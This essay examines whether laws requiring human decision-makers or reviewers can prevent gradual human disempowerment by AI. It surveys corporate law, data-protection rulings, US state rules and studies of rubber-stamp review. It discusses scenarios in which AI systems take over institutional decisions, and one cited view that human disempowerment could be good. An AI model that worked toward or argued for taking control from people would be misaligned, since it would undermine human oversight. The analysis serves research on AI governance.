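# Will law keep humans in the loop? The legitimacy objection to gradual disempowerment

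## The objection and the rubber-stamp reply

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people could lose control of their economies, governments and culture as artificial intelligence replaces human work in many small steps, without any AI system or group of people seizing power. A leading statement of it is *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which contrasts it with the older scenario of an abrupt takeover. Each step is ordinary. A firm hands its purchasing to software that buys better, or a ministry lets a model draft its letters. No single step takes control away from anybody, but together they might, and Kulveit and colleagues think the loss could become effectively irreversible.

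The argument starts from why institutions serve people. People control institutions partly by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions need them. A state that depends on taxpayers, clerks and soldiers has to keep them alive, educated and more or less willing. Those same people use discretion in applying its rules. A clerk can overlook a late form when the rule would ruin somebody, and a soldier can refuse to fire. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and a coauthor of the paper, gave an example in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Anyone who announces on the radio today that he is the new president must still persuade the commanders and soldiers, and a doubtful listener can telephone a soldier and ask. With an automated army, whoever holds the administrator's password has nobody to persuade. As AI takes over an institution's work, this second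 kind of control gradually disappears, leaving only votes and purchases, while the systems that produce wealth also shape what voters read and what governments want.

The legitimacy objection holds that gradual disempowerment will stop short of the posts that matter. Legitimacy here means the accepted right of a person or body to make binding decisions. It doesn't depend on the quality of those decisions, so a judge who sentences badly still has it. A program that sentenced more consistently than any judge would still lack that right, so the usual case for automation, that the machine does the job better and for less money, doesn't answer the objection. Duvenaud expects that once machines operate better than surgeons, people will think it irresponsible to put a human surgeon in charge. He may well be right about surgeons, whose standing comes from skill, but a judge's standing comes largely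 from appointment.

Set out as premises, in a reconstruction that follows no single author, the objection runs:

1. Law reserves certain posts and decisions for human beings. An eligibility rule allows only a human being to hold a post, such as company director. A review rule requires a human to examine a machine's output before it takes effect.
2. These laws will last, because the public expects a person in such posts and lawmakers answer to the public.
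3. Whoever holds the post controls the decision.
4. Therefore people will keep control of the decisions that steer courts, agencies and companies.

The first premise is true in many places, though statutes differ in what they require of the human. The second is a forecast, and it is less certain than it looks because it depends on public expectations, which can change. Duvenaud points out that the law already forbids employers to hire twelve-year-olds, however little they charge. He expects people to come to see adults in much the same way, as too unreliable to be involved in anything important. If that happens, the public expectations that now help keep human judges in place would favor removing them.

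Premise 3 is a substantive claim, though it can look like a definition. It assumes that a formal role (a post or power that the law assigns to a person) carries effective influence, meaning how much the outcome would have differed if that person had judged differently. The two usually went together when only people could make decisions.

### Where the power goes

Kulveit and colleagues challenge this link. In their account, parliaments and elections formally continue but come to mean less. Politicians "might ostensibly make the decisions" while AI systems advise them on which laws to pass, write the text, and explain what the existing law is. None of this requires anyone to break a rule or leave a post. In companies, competition gives managers a reason to delegate to AI, whatever the law says about who is in charge, because a firm whose managers work through each investment or supply contract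 themselves will move more slowly than a rival that delegates.

"Gradual Disempowerment" does discuss laws that mandate human oversight, among other ways to limit the influence of AI, but it describes such measures mostly as "stopgaps". The word suits a law that leaves incentives unchanged, because everyone subject to it still gains by doing as little as possible to comply.

The result is commonly called a rubber stamp, a human approval that the law requires but that almost never changes the outcome. Rubber stamps can be hard to recognise. An official who reads every draft closely and agrees with nearly all of them has real influence, because she would have stopped a bad one. A colleague who signs without reading has no influence, but her record of approvals looks the same because signatures don't show what an official would have done with a different draft.

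In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud uses the English monarchy as a historical example. He asks how kings who owned everything and held absolute power ended up as figureheads with very little freedom to act. The British crown still has to assent to every act of parliament, but no monarch has refused since 1708. Duvenaud also cites the aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, who owned the land, had the political connections and mostly knew the entrepreneurs, but still missed most of the new wealth. He fears that people will become the "useless head of state" of a machine economy they do not understand.

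The monarchy is a strong counterexample to premise 3, because the monarch has kept legal power for centuries but no longer decides anything. It is weaker as a forecast. Kings lost their power to ministers and members of parliament who wanted it and organised to get it, whereas the drafting software in a government office need not want anything. For the analogy to hold, something else must play the role that ambition played in England, and the paper proposes competition. Duvenaud acknowledges that he has no "slam-dunk story" for how human owners would stop collecting even a small rent from the machine economy, though he says their position would be very vulnerable.

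Some people would also question whether the kings' decline was bad. Matthew Barnett, commenting on *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, 2025), the forum post that announced the paper, observed that the aristocracy lost influence because of industrialisation and that hardly anyone now regrets it. He thinks a gradual and peaceful human disempowerment could likewise be good from an impartial point of view. His argument is about whether the loss of influence would matter, so it doesn't support the legitimacy objection, which is that the loss will not happen.

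### Forty files or 960

A law can stay unchanged while the human influence behind it shrinks. In a made-up example, an official who decides benefit claims works a 480-minute day and spends 12 minutes on each file, so she gets through 40. Her agency then buys a system that drafts a decision on every claim, and she receives 960 drafts a day, which leaves her 30 seconds for each. If the law requires only an official's signature, she complies with it both before and after the change.

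Thirty seconds is enough to check a name and read a summary, which the same system probably wrote. If one draft in a hundred is wrong, she receives nine or ten bad decisions each day and will catch the ones with obvious faults. Spending the old 12 minutes on each of the 960 drafts would take 11,520 minutes, a full day's work for 24 officials. The agency can therefore comply with the same statute by paying either one official or 24.

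She could spend 12 minutes on each of the 20 files that the system marks as difficult, but that would use half her day and leave about 15 seconds for each of the other 940. The system's markings would also determine which claimants get a human reader. Or she could draw 40 files at random, read those properly and sign the other 920 unread. A random sample would expose a fault that runs through many drafts, so she would keep some influence over the system. But a claimant whose file went wrong in an unusual way would have only a 1 in 24 chance of having it read.

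The strength of the pressure depends on whom the law binds. Suppose a statute required private insurers, rather than a benefits agency, to spend 12 minutes reading each claim, and a regulator audited the time. Every insurer would then have to employ 24 reviewers for every 960 claims a day. None could undercut the others by skimping, and the cost would pass to customers, who couldn't switch to a firm that skipped the reading. The race that Kulveit and colleagues describe would be much weaker in such a market. A law that required only a signature would not weaken it, because each insurer could comply by paying one salary and would still compete to cut any spending beyond that.

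Competition, backlogs and lobbying can weaken even the stricter law. A foreign insurer not bound by it can offer the same policy for less. Duvenaud thinks the point also applies to states, and that those that let people participate meaningfully will probably be at a disadvantage against those that don't. A benefits agency has no foreign rival, but it can build up a backlog. If 960 claims arrive each day and one official reads 40 of them properly, the backlog grows by 920 a day, or 4,600 in a working week, and a minister who proposes shorter readings can truthfully say that people are waiting for money they need. Firms that must pay 23 extra salaries for every 960 files a day also have a continuing reason to lobby for repeal, and Kulveit and colleagues treat lobbying as one of the channels through which economic power turns into political power.

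This is a problem for the objection because premises 2 and 3 are in tension. The laws most likely to last are the cheap ones, which require only a name and a signature. Laws that require the official to exercise judgment are expensive, and they become more so as the machine's output per hour rises.

### Would the powerful let go?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online essay that its author describes as very rough notes, mainly objects that people with power tend to notice when they are losing it. The essay accepts that people will do almost none of the work or the deciding, but argues that if AI is aligned, meaning it reliably pursues what its principals want, "the humans with formal power over the state will keep their power". The author asks for a concrete account of how the American and Chinese leaderships and the heads of the top AI companies, a few dozen people in all, would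 lose power. They would have truthful and extremely capable assistants to warn them. They are also few enough to bargain with one another, and their repeated dealings make cooperation easier to sustain. The author guesses that a future in which everyone loses power despite technical alignment is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

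The same reasoning applies to companies. Shareholders and board members can let AI run the business day to day as long as they still decide who spends the profits. They have a selfish reason to vote down any change that would take away their power, and they don't need public spirit or coordination to do it.

One answer is that competition favours organisations that don't insist on human control. Imagine that one organisation tells its AI to make it as powerful as possible, and another gives the same order but requires that its people stay in charge. If that requirement puts the second at any disadvantage, the first pulls ahead. How much this matters depends on whether the loss happens once or continues. To use illustrative figures again, an organisation that gives up 5 percent of its resources at the start and then grows as fast as its rival stays at 95 percent of the rival's size. If human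 control instead holds its growth to 5 percent a year against the rival's 10, it is about a tenth of the rival's size after fifty years. Those who think the powerful will keep control tend to assume a one-off loss, in which an organisation makes its AI loyal and then lets it compete as fiercely as any other.

That picture is reasonable for owners, since a shareholder who reserves only the final say over profits slows nothing down. But the legitimacy objection is mainly about judges, officials and directors, whose job is to make decisions one at a time, so their involvement adds delay to every file. The defence therefore works best for owners, who least need a statute to protect their influence, and does little for the official with 960 drafts.

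Her case also shows why it matters whom an AI system is aligned with. A drafting system can be perfectly loyal to the ministry that bought it and still give the official who signs its drafts no influence. Duvenaud raised the same worry about citizens in the 80,000 Hours interview, where he said that a government may keep AI systems that do whatever it says and allow everyone else only restricted versions, which would not, for instance, help organise an effective protest. He also does not think good advice is enough for those at the top. Everyone may see a war coming, or watch a company grow more bureaucratic, and still fail to stop it. Heads of companies and governments already spend much of their time on what their institutions require, and an honest assistant's warning does not stop a rival from acting if they hold back.

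*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* largely grants that most people could lose their influence, but denies that the last few dozen would. Its author even considers a handover to well-aligned AI desirable, because people are selfish and often incompetent, and because what matters is whether decisions turn out as people would have wanted. The author also tried to construct the strongest version of the opposing case, and found it more convincing than expected. In that case, some twenty leading AI companies are spread across several rival blocs, and customers come to prefer systems that flatter them and play down the danger. On either view, holding a legally required post does not give people the control that the objection assumes. If the few keep control, they do so through ownership and loyal machines, while officials further down the hierarchy merely keep signing off on decisions.

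### The missing revolt

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks that both sides leave out the public. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he objects that gradual scenarios contain only feedback that makes matters worse. In these scenarios, economic losses weaken people's political influence, which deepens those losses, and nobody pushes back. He finds this hard to reconcile with history. English textile workers, the Luddites, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers broke threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. More recently, the Writers Guild of America went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. He adds that the workers now under threat are often highly skilled and may organise better than weavers could. He also doubts that disempowerment would be global, since the European Union, China and the United States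 already regulate AI in very different ways.

If he is right, premise 2 gets stronger. Protective laws come about because voters get angry and professions go on strike, and a government that fears unrest may defend those laws against lobbying. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes a related point in support of the premise, that a slow process leaves time to see what is going wrong and respond.

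Jedlička draws on reactance theory, a psychological theory that people fight to restore a freedom when they perceive a threat to it. The weavers could see the looms, and a laid-off screenwriter knows that she has lost her job. But the official in the example still has her post, salary and legal powers, and the claimant still receives a letter with a human name at the bottom, so the public has little sign that people have lost influence. Even a union that takes up the matter may find it easier to win a guarantee of posts than a guarantee of minutes per file. That would add another rule that is easy to meet without giving officials enough time for each file.

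Claimants may still notice rubber-stamping, because a refusal that ignores the main document in the file looks like one nobody read before signing. Enough such refusals will lead to appeals, newspaper stories and lawsuits. Jedlička himself allows that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest breaks out, seemingly from nowhere. Until then, the claimant's best protection is whatever a court requires the official to have done before signing.

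## What statutes and courts demand of the human

A court's demands on the person who signs depend on the kind of law it applies. An eligibility rule concerns who that person is. Section 141(b) of Delaware's General Corporation Law, which governs many of the largest American companies, requires every director to be "a natural person", meaning a human being rather than a company or other legal entity. Section 76(3) of the German Stock Corporation Act restricts the management board to natural persons with full legal capacity. Section 155 of the UK Companies Act 2006 requires only that at least one director be a natural person, so companies can fill the other seats.

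A board that adopted a model's recommendation at every meeting would satisfy all three. The duties that concern a director's thinking are in other provisions. Section 173 of the British act requires directors to exercise independent judgment, and section 76(1) of the German one requires the board to manage the company on its own responsibility. Delaware's section 141(e) protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees and carefully chosen experts. It refers to those experts as persons, so a director who relied directly on a model might not be protected. The protection would probably apply again if an officer put the model's report to the board under his own name.

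Delaware's judges have punished directors for approving what they had not examined. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the state's supreme court found Trans Union's directors grossly negligent because they had agreed to sell the company after a two-hour meeting and a 20-minute talk by the chief executive, without reading the merger agreement. A year later the legislature let companies adopt charter clauses that spare directors from paying damages for such carelessness, and most large companies did so. Directors still have a duty to be informed, but those who breach it in good faith now rarely risk having to pay damages.

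Constitutions protect judges in similarly brief terms. Article 92 of Germany's Basic Law entrusts judicial power to "the judges", and Article 97 makes them independent and subject only to the law. Parliament could hardly make a program's recommendation binding on a court without breaching Article 97, but neither article settles who does the research or writes the first draft. Article 103 bears more directly on this. It gives everyone a right to a hearing in court, which the Federal Constitutional Court takes to mean that judges must note and consider what the parties submit. A judge who signed an unread draft would breach that duty, but a litigant would struggle to prove it. The Constitutional Court ordinarily presumes that judges have considered the submissions, and a complainant needs specific signs that they did not, such as a ruling that ignores the central argument.

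### A company with nobody in it

Delaware's natural-person rule covers only corporations. The members who own a limited liability company (LLC), another common American form, can largely write their own management rules in an operating agreement. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued in a series of articles from 2014 that this freedom allows a company with no humans in it. In his example, one person founds an LLC as its only member, adopts an operating agreement that commits the company to do whatever a piece of software decides, and then withdraws. The company can still own property, make contracts and sue. A uniform act that a number of states have adopted dissolves an LLC after 90 days without members, but Bayern pointed out that the act does not list this provision among the rules an operating agreement may not change.

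Matthew Scherer, an American lawyer who has written on the legal status of AI, disputed Bayern's reading of the statutes. Delaware's LLC law is also less permissive, because it dissolves a company that has lost its last member unless someone joins within a set time. Lynn LoPucki, a law professor then at UCLA, accepted Bayern's argument and doubted that states would close the gap, since they compete for company registrations.

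If Bayern is right, the law does not reserve control of companies for people as firmly as the legitimacy objection assumes. But gradual disempowerment doesn't depend on his argument, because a founder who wants software to run the business can remain the sole member and never interfere. This achieves nearly the same thing with much less legal risk.

### When does a human count?

A review rule applies to the decision, whatever job the human holds. The best known is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by statute or based on the person's explicit consent. The word "solely" seems to invite rubber-stamping, because a lender could pay one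 employee to click "approve" and then claim that its decisions were no longer solely automated.

The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay, and a bank had refused a loan to someone with a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and the bank had made the decision. But according to the German court that referred the case, banks refused such applicants almost every time. The Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant couldn't get an explanation from either company, because the agency had decided nothing and the bank didn't know how the score was calculated. In effect, the court treated the step that largely determined the outcome as the decision, even though a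 human at the bank acted after it.

When the same company runs the software and employs the reviewer, a court has to look at the reviewer's work. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal did this in April 2023, in a case that drivers brought against Uber after it closed their accounts over suspected fraud. Uber said that specialist staff had examined the cases, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021. The appeal judges found that Uber had not shown what qualifications the staff had or what they contributed beyond the system's findings, and they saw no sign that anyone had talked to the drivers. They concluded that the human involvement was little more than symbolic and that the decisions therefore counted as automated.

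British law has since adopted the same test but loosened the restrictions on decisions that fail it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR from 5 February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if it lacks "meaningful human involvement", so rubber-stamping a machine's decision no longer makes it a human one. The Act also made solely automated decisions generally lawful, except where they use sensitive data such as health records. The new Article 22C entitles the person affected to information about the decision, a chance to comment on it and contest it, and human intervention on request. Article 22D lets a minister specify by regulation which kinds of involvement count as meaningful.

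Someone refused by a British public body can also argue that the official didn't inquire enough. In the *Tameside* case of 1976, about an education secretary who tried to overrule a local council's plans for its schools, Lord Diplock held that a decision-maker must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. An official who signs a machine's draft without opening the file has arguably taken no such steps. But judges leave the extent of the inquiry largely to the official and intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it sufficient, so spending thirty seconds on an accurate summary might be enough.

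Article 14 of the EU's AI Act starts earlier, by requiring companies that build high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, to design them so that people can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough), and override or stop them. Article 26 requires the organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. In an opinion piece, *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, McClune (2026) complains that nobody has said how companies are to do this. A more serious weakness is that Article 14 mostly ensures only that people can intervene. It requires an actual check for only one use, remote biometric identification, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. For other high-risk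 uses, a reviewer who could override the system but never does is hard to fault under Article 14.

### Corroborating a dismissal

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 947 on 30 September 2026. From 1 July 2027, it bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. As SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) explains, an employer that relies "primarily" on such a system must have a human reviewer corroborate the output with other information, such as personnel records, the work itself or interviews with witnesses. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it misleading, the employer may not use it. A worker who is disciplined or dismissed on the basis of corroborated output receives a written notice that a system was primarily responsible and that a human corroborated the result.

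A signature or a power to override would not be enough to meet this standard. Amazon's supervisors already had the power to override when the company dismissed about 300 full-time workers for inefficiency at a Baltimore warehouse between August 2017 and September 2018. Its lawyer had described a system that generated warnings and terminations without input from supervisors. SB 947 would require somebody to compare each finding with other evidence. If that evidence is a supervisor's evaluation consisting mostly of figures from the scanners that produced the warning, agreement between the two proves very little.

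The penalties are also small, at up to $500 per violation. If proper corroboration takes two hours of a manager's time at $40 an hour, it costs the employer $80. Leaving aside bad publicity, skipping the check would save money as long as regulators imposed the $500 penalty in fewer than 16% of such cases. An employer can also deny that it relied "primarily" on the system. Someone then has to find out what the manager did, and the employer holds most of the evidence.

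### One rejection in Colorado

Colorado has tackled this problem of evidence. The General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, covers automated tools that "materially influence" decisions about jobs, housing, credit, insurance, health care, education or public benefits. A tool materially influences a decision if its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. The state's Department of Law, headed by the attorney general, adopted detailed rules in November 2026. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), an article in a newsletter for recruiters, quotes the key provisions, Rules 6.2 and 6.3.

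Suppose a firm in Denver rejects an applicant for a bookkeeping job. Its software gave her 58 points out of 100, and the hiring manager saw the score.

1. The attorney general establishes that the software produced a score about this applicant, and that the manager saw it before or while deciding. The software's own logs may well be enough.
2. From those facts alone, the rule presumes that the score materially influenced the rejection. The attorney general does not have to prove what went on in the manager's head.
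3. The firm now has to produce evidence to the contrary. It can show that the manager independently reviewed substantial information other than the score, and had the necessary time, expertise and authority to do so. A decision that went against the score also counts in its favour.
4. If the manager interviewed the applicant, looked at samples of her work and kept notes, the firm can probably rebut the presumption. If the manager hired the top name on a ranked list and looked at nothing else, it cannot.

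Without the presumption, the attorney general would have to show whether a manager who agreed with the software had simply followed it, using records that only the firm could have made. The German presumption about judges works the other way, so the complainant has to find any gap in the judge's review. The benefits official with 30 seconds per draft would fare badly under Colorado's approach, because the log of her approvals would be evidence that she had too little time for an independent review.

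Business groups think the presumption is unfair. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, says it confuses correlation with causation. The October draft presumed influence when the decision-maker had reviewed the output and the outcome was consistent with it, so the presumption would also cover a trained reviewer who reached the same answer independently. Crenshaw is correct that agreement doesn't prove influence, but the presumption only determines who has to produce the records, and the employer is the one who can keep them. A bigger worry is that firms will learn to fabricate these records, for example by having the software that ranks applicants also fill in a form stating that the manager spent 12 minutes on a file.

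An earlier option would have made such paperwork less useful. Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) proposed two standards for comment in August. Under the first, an employer's evidence could include a record of the decision-maker's judgment from before they saw the machine's output. The second accepted an independent review of other information, whether it took place before or after the decision-maker saw the output. The department chose the second for its October draft. The first came closer to measuring effective influence, since anyone can compare a judgment written down beforehand with the final decision.

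If the Denver firm loses the argument over the presumption, the act covers its tool, which is not in itself a breach. The firm must have told applicants about the software in advance and must explain the software's role to a rejected applicant within 30 days. The August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), also required this explanation to describe what any human reviewer did, which would give applicants a sign of rubber-stamping that they now lack. An applicant who asks for human review should get it within 45 days, and the adopted rules bar AI from assisting. A firm that does all this may still let software make the first decision by itself.

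The act's strictest wording applies to that second look. The reviewer must be trained, have authority to override the decision, consider the available primary evidence, and "not default to the system output". Crenshaw described the statute as requiring only training and authority, omitting the two conditions that a reviewer who simply approves the system's decisions would fail. But the act makes a generous exception by requiring this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the adopted rules set out when companies may decline a request. A firm that rejects more applicants by machine would face higher review costs, and so have a stronger case for refusing reviews.

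The act also exempts tools that people use solely to summarise, organise, draft or route information for human review. A system that drafts a refusal is probably not exempt, because a draft refusal amounts to a recommendation. A system that only summarises the file could be exempt, even if the official reads nothing else and the summary omits the decisive document.

California's privacy regulations, which take effect on the same day as Colorado's act, offer companies a clearer exemption. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that they cover only tools that replace human decision-making, and that a human counts if he or she knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. The employment law firm Littler points out that an employer that meets this test is exempt from the rules, but doubts that this is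 practical when software ranks thousands of online applicants for a few jobs. The exemption at least gives firms a financial reason to pay for real review. The tech industry association CCIA (2026) asked Colorado for something much weaker, a presumption that general-purpose AI tools fall outside the act wherever a human "retains full decision authority". A human can meet that condition without reviewing anything, as the benefits official does with the drafts she has no time to read.

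### Rules that lawmakers take back

Colorado's history also shows how fragile such rules can be. The state passed a broader AI law in 2024, which never took effect. The law firm Venable's *Colorado's New AI Law* (2026) attributes its replacement to sustained political and legal pressure, both local and national. The AI company xAI has already challenged the narrower successor, and Staney reports that a court order has paused enforcement until two weeks after a judge rules on the challenge. Firms will also have 60 days to cure a violation, and the attorney general's office has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations".

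Other legislatures have retreated too. The EU's high-risk duties, including Article 14, were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment has moved them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. In California, Governor Newsom vetoed a predecessor of SB 947 in October 2025, and the version that passed no longer requires employers to tell workers in advance which systems they use. Even eligibility rules can stall. The British Parliament voted in 2015 to require every company director to be a natural person, with exceptions, but a decade later ministers had not brought the section into force.

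This record partly supports the expectation that cheap rules outlast expensive ones. Delaware's natural-person requirement costs companies almost nothing, so they have little reason to lobby against it. Kulveit and colleagues' word "stopgaps" fits the review duties that lawmakers postponed before anyone had to comply. But there are long-lived exceptions. Since 1978 France has barred courts from basing a ruling that assesses a person's behaviour on automated profiling, and the EU first adopted its right against solely automated decisions in 1995. In SCHUFA and the Uber case, judges made an old rule stricter without new legislation.

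Those cases reached court because the people affected could bring them. A loan applicant and a group of Uber drivers disputed the companies' accounts of who had made the decisions, and the drivers had to appeal before a court examined the human review closely. Under SB 947 workers cannot sue, and Colorado's act gives rejected applicants no new right to sue. In both states, finding a human review that is only a formality will depend on public officials having the time to look for it.

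## What studies of human reviewers show

Laws on human review assume that someone with the time, training and authority to reject a machine's output will reject it when it is wrong. Green (2022) examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people mostly cannot do the oversight required of them, and that the policies can do harm by making faulty systems look safe. In a policy brief on the EU's draft AI Act, Walter (2023) proposed relying on human monitors only where someone has proved that they prevent harm in the case at hand.

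Much of this pessimism goes back to research on automation bias. In the 1990s psychologists put pilots and students in simulated cockpits with automated aids that sometimes failed. Some missed a problem because the aid had raised no alarm. Others followed a wrong instruction even though their own instruments contradicted it. The official who approves benefit claims could similarly overlook a medical report that the machine's summary leaves out, or sign a recommended refusal when the file shows that the claimant qualifies.

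Officials don't always defer to machines, though. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc reported three Dutch experiments in 2023, the last of them with 1,345 civil servants. Participants made a decision with the help of a prediction, which they were told came from either an algorithm or a human expert. They followed the algorithm no more closely than the expert. That counts against a special deference to machines, but participants may have trusted both sources too much. The civil servants were also probably warier of algorithms than officials elsewhere. They took part soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority, relying partly on a risk-scoring algorithm, had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud.

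### Rejected advice, absorbed bias

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested the kind of oversight that the AI Act relies on. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a borrowed stake to pay back, so a good choice earned the professional more money. About a third of the professionals chose without a model's help. Another third saw grades from a model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told both of these groups which kind of model it was.

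The professionals ignored much of the advice, though most would have earned more by always following it. When the model graded one applicant two steps above the other, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time. The biased model still changed whom they chose. Professionals working alone had favoured women, while those with the biased model favoured men. They followed the biased model as readily as the fair one, and when they overrode the fair one, they tended to pick the sort of applicant they already preferred. Reviewers can therefore reject nearly half of a model's clear recommendations and still make choices that reflect its bias.

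Participants had only a few euros at stake in each choice and saw just six facts about each applicant, so the experiment can't show how bank staff would treat a full loan file. Interviews with 13 participants suggest that real workplaces may be worse in one respect, because the interviewees saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. The Commission's EU Policy Lab, in *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

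Reviewers did better in a trial where the software made its answers easy to check. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 66 law students reviewed debt-collection files from the Los Angeles court. A default judgment is a ruling for the creditor because the debtor never responded, so the reviewer may be the only person who looks for faults in the claim. After 80 minutes of training, each student reviewed 12 files, with up to ten minutes for each. In half the reviews, students had an AI assistant that checked the file against seven legal requirements, such as proof that the debt was not too old, and cited the passage supporting each answer.

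Students with the assistant got 5.3 percentage points more of the requirements right and took about a quarter less time. They corrected most of its mistakes but accepted a few wrong answers on points that the unaided students got right. Very few files had a defect serious enough to end the case. Each group did 11 reviews of such files, and the unaided students rejected the file in eight of them and the assisted students in nine.

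Worledge and colleagues also scored the answers the assistant gave on its own, which roughly shows what the students contributed. Students working with the assistant beat it by one to three percentage points on six requirements and did two points worse on the seventh. Differences this small could be due to chance. If they are real, a court that dropped the human reader would lose little accuracy, and anyone who wanted to keep the reader would have to defend that choice on grounds of legitimacy.

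### Judges who disagree

Judges in American bail hearings have worked with risk scores for years, and they often overrule them. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly chose whether the judge would see a scoring tool's recommendation in each of 1,891 cases. The tool uses the defendant's age and criminal history to recommend either cash bail or release without a deposit. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports that judges' decisions differed from the tool's recommendation in about 24% of cases when they saw it and about 30% when they did not.

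Most records of human review lack the second figure, which shows how often the judges would have disagreed with the tool if left alone. The difference between the two figures, about six cases in 100, is the tool's effect on agreement, and judges kept control of the rest. The recommendations did not make their decisions more accurate, and a court that always followed the tool would have done worse, mainly because the tool recommended cash bail for people who would have caused no trouble. But the study covers one county and a choice between two options. A judge who receives a number also still has to work out the reasons, which a drafted ruling would supply.

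Overrides can also make decisions worse. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. The judges overrode the algorithm in 18% of cases, rejecting 12% of its recommendations to release and more than half of its recommendations to detain. The advice still influenced them, since the share of defendants released dropped by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation switches from release to detain.

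To evaluate the overrides, the economists had to estimate how people in jail would have behaved if released. They could do so because the courts assigned cases to judges almost at random and some judges released many more people than others. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate, so that judges were not marked down just for being lenient. Nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing at random whom to override. The tenth who beat it seem to have used relevant facts that the algorithm lacked, while weaker judges gave weight to details such as an out-of-state address, which predicts little.

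These judges have effective influence, which supports the premise that whoever holds the post controls the decision. But most of them use it badly by the law's own measure of whether defendants return to court and avoid new arrests. Angelova and colleagues say that automating release decisions could substantially reduce misconduct. A legislator could quote them to argue against requiring a judge at all, or cite Dane County's results to argue for requiring one.

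Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed this research in *Man and Machine*. They found that judges often override the scores and that the scores have modest effects on bail and sentencing, with no sign that judges rely on them too much. In Virginia, the influence of sentencing scores declined over time. But most of the tools in use are simple formulas that predate modern machine learning, so the review provides little evidence about judges working with language models.

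An official who can blame the machine for a bad outcome has a reason to agree with it, even when she has read the file and has doubts, so blame may matter as much as trust. In Kentucky, where judges received recommendations in some bail cases but not others, the economist Alex Albright found that lenient recommendations raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in borderline cases. Her results fit the idea that a judge who follows the recommendation has less to fear if the defendant commits a crime. Recommendations to detain had a similar effect before elections. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) report that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow them for high-risk defendants just before the vote, and soon returned to their usual practice.

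### Ten thousand signatures a month

Records from Polish job centres look much more like rubber-stamping. From 2014 to 2019 the centres used a computer profile, built from 24 pieces of information, to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could apply for. The digital rights group Fundacja Panoptykon examined the system using statistics from 100 labour offices and interviews with officials and unemployed people. Jędrzej Niklas, a legal scholar who worked on that study, wrote for the research organisation AlgorithmWatch in 2019 that clerks had questioned fewer than one in 100 results. He attributed this to lack of time, fear of supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective.

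*Profiling von Arbeitslosen* (2018), an earlier article by Niklas for the Berlin research institute HIIG, describes more varied behaviour. The profile's designers meant it as advice, but many clerks treated the computer's answer as final. Others used it as one part of a wider assessment, and some adjusted it to suit what the unemployed person wanted. A clerk who knows which answers lead to which group can determine the result during the interview, and then has nothing to override. The figure of one in 100 may therefore understate those clerks' influence, but it is probably a fair guide for clerks who let the computer decide.

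ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, reported in March 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software compared each patient's diagnosis with the tests and treatments that Cigna would cover for it, and doctors signed off on the mismatches in batches. A former Cigna doctor said that submitting 50 of them took about ten seconds. Nobody can assess a patient's medical need that quickly, however good the software is.

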